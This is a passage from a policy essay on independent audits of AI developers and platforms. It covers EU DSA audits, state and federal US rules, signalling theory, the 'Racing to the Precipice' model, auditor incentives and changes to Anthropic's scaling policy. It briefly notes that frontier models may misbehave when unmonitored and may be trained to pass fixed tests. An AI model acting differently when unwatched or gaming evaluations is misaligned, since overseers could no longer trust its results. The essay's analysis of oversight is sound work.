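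Auditors gave no opinion on many of those questions. The accounting firm KPMG found that they issued disclaimers of opinion, meaning they declined to reach a conclusion, on some obligations of every platform the Commission was investigating. In two cases, the disclaimer covered the whole audit. Auditors may reasonably want to avoid prejudging an investigation by a regulator with greater powers, but as a result the public learned least from the audits about the platforms' most doubtful conduct.

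DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or make meaningful judgements about risks to society, especially those from recommender systems, which choose what each user sees. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but it's much harder to tell whether the platform missed an important risk. Auditors who avoid that question can't do much to identify risks proactively.

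FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was more willing to criticise its client. Some of its unfavourable findings concerned obligations that the Commission was investigating at the time. X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X may have had other reasons for the change, but other auditors could see that a critical firm had lost the work. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random removed this pressure to be lenient, but the DSA has no equivalent.

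### Accounting methods and changing algorithms

Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) have a legal right to all relevant data and to the company's premises, but access alone hasn't led to thorough tests. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026), a study of the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, found that auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as reading policies, interviewing managers, watching staff carry out a procedure and repeating selected checks.

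These methods suit a control that should keep working the same way unless someone changes it. A recommender system responds to each user's behaviour, so a correct policy and a successful demonstration don't show what millions of different people will see. The platform's own explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos.

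They propose simulating users instead. For example, the DSA forbids platforms to show children advertisements based on profiling. To test this, an auditor could create accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, have half of them watch football videos and the other half make-up videos, and compare the advertisements. If the football accounts see many more advertisements for boots, the platform would have to explain the difference, however good its written policy is. But small choices, such as how long each account watches, can change the result, so auditors would need to repeat the test under several conditions.

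The law is vague, which makes it hard to compare platforms. For instance, it requires them to explain their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language" but doesn't define the phrase, so platforms and auditors developed their own tests. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined audits of 19 platforms and search engines and also found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency data.

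The European Commission uses the audits as one of several sources of information for its own supervision. This is sensible because the Commission can investigate further where an audit looks weak. New York City's department could also have investigated further but rarely did.

### Who must audit frontier developers?

The main rules for frontier developers differ most in whether a company can refuse an audit.

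| Rule | Who is covered | What the outsider checks | Who does the work | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks | An independent third party hired by the developer | The state attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to take part | Compliance with state law | An independent verification organisation | No penalty for staying out |
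| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, as far as audits are concerned | Nothing | Nobody | No audit duty to enforce |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it and have models posing systemic risk | The risks of a particular model | A qualified external evaluator | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Whether each company's controls work as intended | An external auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board |

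Of these rules, only Illinois's requires developers to have an annual audit. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York State also have laws on frontier AI safety, but neither requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

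### What Illinois repairs and what it repeats

Illinois does not repeat New York City's most obvious mistake, which is letting a company avoid an audit by redescribing how much weight it gives to a score. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois audit duty applies to companies that train a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. But the threshold leaves out a developer with an equally dangerous model and revenue of $400 million.

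The duty also falls on the company that builds the model. An auditor hired by a New York employer may have to ask a software vendor for data, whereas an auditor in Illinois will work for the company that has the weights, test results and staff. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes the law as setting requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing and keeping the results. How useful the requirements are will depend on whether auditors can run their own tests or mostly read documents. Running their own tests would allow something close to AI Assurance Level 2, while mostly reading documents might not reach even Level 1.

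Illinois also sets standards for auditors' competence and screens them for conflicts of interest, including financial ties (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes specific criteria for independence). But the developer still hires the auditor, so it could change auditors as X did. Illinois could prevent this by having a public body appoint the auditor.

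The law and the developer each set part of the standard for the audit. Auditors will check compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. The developer writes the framework itself and must describe how it ensures that staff follow it.

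This should help auditors catch a company that breaks its own promises or, like OpenAI with sycophancy, never tests whether it keeps them. But a developer can make an audit easier to pass by promising less. If one company commits to 20 specific tests and another to "appropriate testing", the more careful company has more ways to fail the audit.

Enforcement in Illinois will depend on whether public officials can judge a technical report. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and Wilson Sonsini notes that private citizens can't sue under it. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency also has an oversight role. If neither office has staff who understand frontier AI, they could accept poor audits, as New York City did. Employees can also report problems through an anonymous internal process and a state hotline, which gives officials another source of information.

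### Voluntary audits in California and Europe

California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework in which independent verification organisations that meet expertise requirements assess AI models and systems. CIO Dive reports that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

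Together, these laws could improve the supply of auditors, which New York City largely left to the market. A public registry would make it easier to spot an auditor who never fails anyone. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part, so California has the same self-selection problem as New York City. Outsiders will at least know that this choice is legal, and won't have to guess whether a company is using an exemption to avoid an audit.

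The registry may also have little to do with frontier AI at first. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that state law already requires. If that definition survived, the registry's rules won't apply to voluntary audits of frontier developers until California makes some of them compulsory.

New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as SB 813, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require audits, so the state has to judge from a company's own documents and reports whether the company is following its framework. This avoids empty audits like some of those in New York City, but the state also gives up independent checking.

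In the EU, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, assess models that pose systemic risks. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already met the Code's standards, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer first decides whether either exception applies, but it has to justify its decision to the European Commission's AI Office.

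The Code sets out the conditions for testing more specifically than the American rules do. It calls for developers to give evaluators suitable access and enough time, and suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. By comparison, SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. However, the Code calls only for evaluations of models, not for audits of companies.

### The White House accord and federal law

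The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

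The companies decide what their controls are meant to do, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The text quoted in the press also doesn't require the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee, to be published.

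President Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding", but it reportedly creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord still improves on New York City's Local Law 144 in one respect, because it makes particular directors responsible for getting problems fixed, while the law only requires employers to disclose a low impact ratio.

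The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. Congress has not done so, nor has it passed a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. An executive order of June 2026 provides for a government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft allowed 90 days for this review, and that the signed version cut this to 30 after industry objected. The review is closer to the testing by AISI and CAISI than to an annual audit of how a company manages risk.

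### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of the companies that Illinois covers. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million audit at the second assurance level would cost about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Staff time and delays could cost more than the auditor's fee. The objection would be much stronger if a state extended the requirement to small developers.

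The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors who produced the New York City reports, and those simple bias audits take far less skill than assessing a frontier developer. If a law requires audits before enough qualified people exist, companies will hire whoever is available. The first DSA audits suggest these will often be accounting firms using methods they already know.

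The Illinois law covers few companies. If a dozen developers qualify and each audit takes 28 person-weeks, as METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic did, the audits would occupy about seven people full-time for a year. Audits ten times as large would need about 70. Finding 70 qualified people without ties to the companies would be hard, though probably not impossible by 2028, and the guaranteed market would encourage more people to train than a voluntary system does.

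Immature standards are harder to fix with money. Nobody knows how to show reliably that a frontier model won't misbehave when it has no sign of being monitored. If lawmakers write today's tests into law, companies may train models to pass them, and auditors may keep using them after the results stop being informative. But if they leave the method open, auditors may do as little as some did in New York City.

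Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the auditor's powers in law and letting a regulator update the tests. They could require access to the model and staff, a description of every test and its limitations, and a record of each version examined. Gerchick and colleagues recommend similar records for hiring software, along with a permanent public archive. These requirements would still be useful after researchers replaced most of the current tests.

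A bad audit can also do harm by making people too confident. One vendor of hiring software claimed that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. Companies make such claims without audits too, but readers may trust them more when they come with an audit required by law.

Publication rules can also discourage honest audits. Wright and colleagues note that an employer who publishes a poor impact ratio may face a discrimination case and has no legal protection for disclosing it. A frontier developer might likewise prefer an auditor who asks few questions if the answers could be used in a lawsuit. Legal protection like that for the NTSB's accident reports would remove one reason to avoid a demanding auditor, but developers could still want a lenient one to protect their sales.

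## Can an audit show others how committed a developer is to safety?

A developer that hires a lenient auditor to protect its sales relies on outsiders treating a pass as a sign of care. Whether a pass deserves that trust depends on how often careless developers pass and whether they find it worthwhile to try. Economists call this a signalling problem. In the standard example, a university degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard or too expensive to finish.

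### When a pass is good evidence of care

Suppose every developer has to take a safety audit, and half of them are careful and always pass. If careless developers pass 20% of the time, a developer that passes has an 83% chance of being careful. If careless developers pass 80% of the time, the chance is 56%, barely better than the 50% people would assume without an audit.

When audits are voluntary, developers also decide whether to apply. Suppose a developer gains 10 points by passing, loses 1 by applying, and loses another 5 if it fails. A careless developer with a 20% chance of passing can expect 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 1 = −3, so it doesn't apply. With an 80% chance, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 6, so it applies. Careless developers apply only if their chance of passing exceeds 40%. Below that, only careful developers take the audit, and a pass is even better evidence than the 83%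 suggests.

Whether an audit shows commitment depends heavily on the penalty for failing. If a developer can keep a failure secret, it loses only the cost of applying. With a benefit of 10 from passing and a cost of 1, a careless developer with a 20% chance of passing can then expect 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so it applies after all. Frontier developers can often keep failures secret, because they can usually fix problems before anyone publishes the results.

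People might value a pass less once they learned how easy it was to get. But careless developers, with an 80% chance of passing, would still gain by applying as long as a pass was worth more than 2.5.

The example also treats care as a fixed trait, but commitment concerns what a developer will do later, when a safeguard delays a profitable release. An auditor could provide better evidence of commitment by reporting the developer's expensive choices, such as how much computing power it gives to safety work.

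### Why careful developers should disclose, and what stops it working

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies with good news should reveal it voluntarily. For example, five developers might deserve safety scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, which only they know. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each deserves the average, 6, so the best developer publishes its score. The remaining four average 5, so the developer with 8 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and outsiders can infer that it is the least safe.

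The argument assumes that developers can stay silent but can't lie, that publishing costs nothing, and that outsiders know every developer has a score to publish. An honest auditor can help prevent lying, but the other two assumptions are harder to satisfy.

Developers can withhold evidence from an audit report and give a respectable reason, such as protecting trade secrets. If half of developers are careless and always redact the evidence about some risk, while careful ones redact it 40% of the time to protect trade secrets, there is a 71% chance that a developer who redacts it is careless. That is grounds for suspicion but far from conclusive. Readers are left with this kind of doubt about Anthropic's redactions from METR's November 2026 assessment.

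A pass is also weaker evidence of care when developers can choose which audits to publish. A careless developer with a 20% chance of passing each audit could secretly commission three independent audits and have a 49% chance of passing at least one. If every developer might be doing this, a published pass implies only a 67% chance that the developer is careful, even if every auditor is honest. A developer that knows which auditor is lenient needs only one audit. Registering every audit before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, would let outsiders notice when a report is never published.

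AI companies' behaviour partly fits the theory. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, asked nine developers to complete a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The five that answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) all scored higher overall than the four that didn't, though Z.ai only just beat Alibaba Cloud. Part of this pattern is automatic, because reviewers can't give credit for practices they don't know about.

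But the theory, if it held fully, would have almost every company disclosing almost everything, and many disclose much less. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies publish about their main models, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed the criteria and added companies, so disclosure may have fallen less than the scores suggest. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is evidently possible, but xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most companies don't seem to think outsiders will punish silence enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

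### Shopping for credit ratings

Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, banks packaged home loans into securities and paid rating agencies to judge how likely those securities were to default. A bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and then hire the ones that offered the best rating. Investors saw the published ratings but not the ones the bank had turned down.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. House prices had collapsed and the agencies' models were poor, so the downgrades alone don't prove that ratings shopping, where issuers pick the agency that offers the best rating, was to blame.

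More direct evidence comes from the economists Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz, who found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is what one would expect if banks had picked the most generous agency.

John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Tang found a different pattern in collateralised debt obligations, which banks built from other debts. Triple-A portions that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated defaulted more often than those that only one of them rated. The agencies also raised ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor used more generous assumptions. So the agencies may have been matching each other's leniency to keep customers, in which case a second rating wouldn't have protected investors.

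Both explanations start with the bank's freedom to choose. Likewise, an AI developer that hires two auditors instead of one may provide little extra assurance if both want to be hired again. Paying auditors centrally, as in Gujarat, would help only if someone other than the developer also chose them. In 2010, the US Congress considered having a board assign rating agencies to securities, but it left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea without adopting it.

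### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI in which more information can increase the danger. In the discussion so far, more information seemed better for everyone except careless developers.

Each team in their model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures their enmity. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on how much safety a team gives up.

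The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Strong enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder enmity, cutting corners matters more (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a rival close behind has to give up safety to stay ahead, but a leader with a large advantage can be careful. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, even if their rival is weaker. This is why public information can be safer than private information when enmity is mild and skill matters little. In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own.

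The model assumes that only one team wins, that every team is equally hostile to the others, and that only the winner's precautions matter. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a company in third place can also cause a disaster.

In the model, teams learn about each other's capability, not each other's safety. It therefore gives a reason to be careful about publishing how fast a company is progressing, as METR did at Anthropic, but not a reason to hide whether its safeguards work. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust, and that teams could agree to take fewer risks than they otherwise would under competition. Such an agreement is more likely to last if auditors can check that everyone is keeping it.

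### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private auditors, which the paper calls regulators, to make AI companies safer. In the model, the law requires every company to use an auditor. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests, and companies see this choice before deciding how safe to be. Auditors that don't invest never catch an unsafe company, and in the paper's main example those that do invest catch 60% of unsafe companies.

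One option is a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. This fails because companies behave safely when they face a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. Once auditors learn not to invest, companies learn that they can be unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues prefer what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every auditor 1.2 but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. A good auditor deters unsafe behaviour and keeps the payment, which leaves a profit of 0.2 after paying for its investment. A poor auditor doesn't make the investment but loses the payment, so it earns nothing.

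In general, the payment has to exceed 1/(1 − p²), where p is a poor auditor's detection probability. If p is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. If p is 50%, it has to exceed 1.33, because poor auditors sometimes get lucky and keep their money.

Even vigilant incentives can fail if companies are reckless no matter what the auditor does. By the paper's formula, a good auditor would then keep the payment only 36% of the time and lose about 0.57 on average, so it would do better not to invest. A much larger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage strict audits where the risks are low, which could slow useful work for little benefit.

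The model has 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy their most successful peers. Frontier AI has only a handful of each, and large companies may plan ahead instead of copying. The model also depends on the government discovering at least some of what auditors miss. The government might discover a rare but catastrophic flaw only after it has caused a catastrophe. Planting flaws for auditors to find would let the government learn sooner which auditors to stop paying.

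### What published scores measure

Outsiders who can't see an audit can look at published scores of developers' safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

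The frameworks were especially weak on identifying risks proactively, and no company scored above 10% for committing to do this. Most companies track two to four familiar dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and few explain why they left others out.

These scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, so a company earns credit for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an incompetent auditor, while one with good practices and a short framework scores badly. A company can also break its promises. xAI said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report such results.

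The AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded companies in six areas, using evidence that included benchmark results, reported incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Some of this evidence is about conduct, but the Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
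|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 12 safety frameworks | Nine companies | Companies' disclosures about their main models |
| Result | 8% to 34%; median 18% | C+ to F | Average of 40 out of 100 |
| Documents or conduct? | Documents | Both, but mostly from public sources | Disclosure |

Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both safety rankings. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would provide, because the institute based its assessment of frameworks on criteria and evidence from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the work of Stelling and colleagues. The rankings differ on Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead because its framework describes threats and monitoring more explicitly, while the institute graded Google DeepMind C and Meta D+.

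Scores can also change what companies write. Stelling and colleagues warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. The law can have the opposite effect, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises vague.

### When a developer rewrites its own rules

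Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risks from its models to acceptable levels, pausing if necessary, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

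An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was following its policy could have passed it both the day before the policy changed and the day after. Outsiders could not have learned from those two results that the company had dropped its most demanding promise. Nor could they have learned that the new version was stricter in other ways, since it required regular risk reports and, in certain circumstances, outside review of them.

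Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it had struggled to tell whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The company says it could instead have defined the requirements for its most dangerous future models so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its choice was more honest, but if it had defined easy requirements, outsiders might have seen an unbroken record of compliance and no change to worry about.

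The research organisation GovAI takes a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The AI Safety Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI had already added a clause about competitors to its framework in April 2025, so not all of them were following Anthropic.

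The old pledge was always a fairly weak signal, because a careless company could have made the same promise and withdrawn it before it became burdensome. The penalty for withdrawing seems to have been small. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's overall grade was C+ before and after. Anthropic may have improved in other areas, but a customer who looked only at the grade would have seen no change.

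Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations in some situations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Audits could help give it that confidence, but only if auditors apply a common standard. If they checked each competitor only against its own rules, Anthropic would learn very little about whether those rules match its recommendations.

The rules have continued to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic also keeps a public log of changes to its safety goals, which records, for example, that it had become sceptical about moving work onto isolated networks within the next one to two years. Such a log lets outsiders see when a goal changes and judge the explanation. Stelling and colleagues found this hard to do when companies revised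 their frameworks without one.

Auditors could make this comparison easier by testing each new model against both the previous and current versions of the developer's rules. If a model passed only under the current version, readers would know the developer had needed to change its rules to release it.
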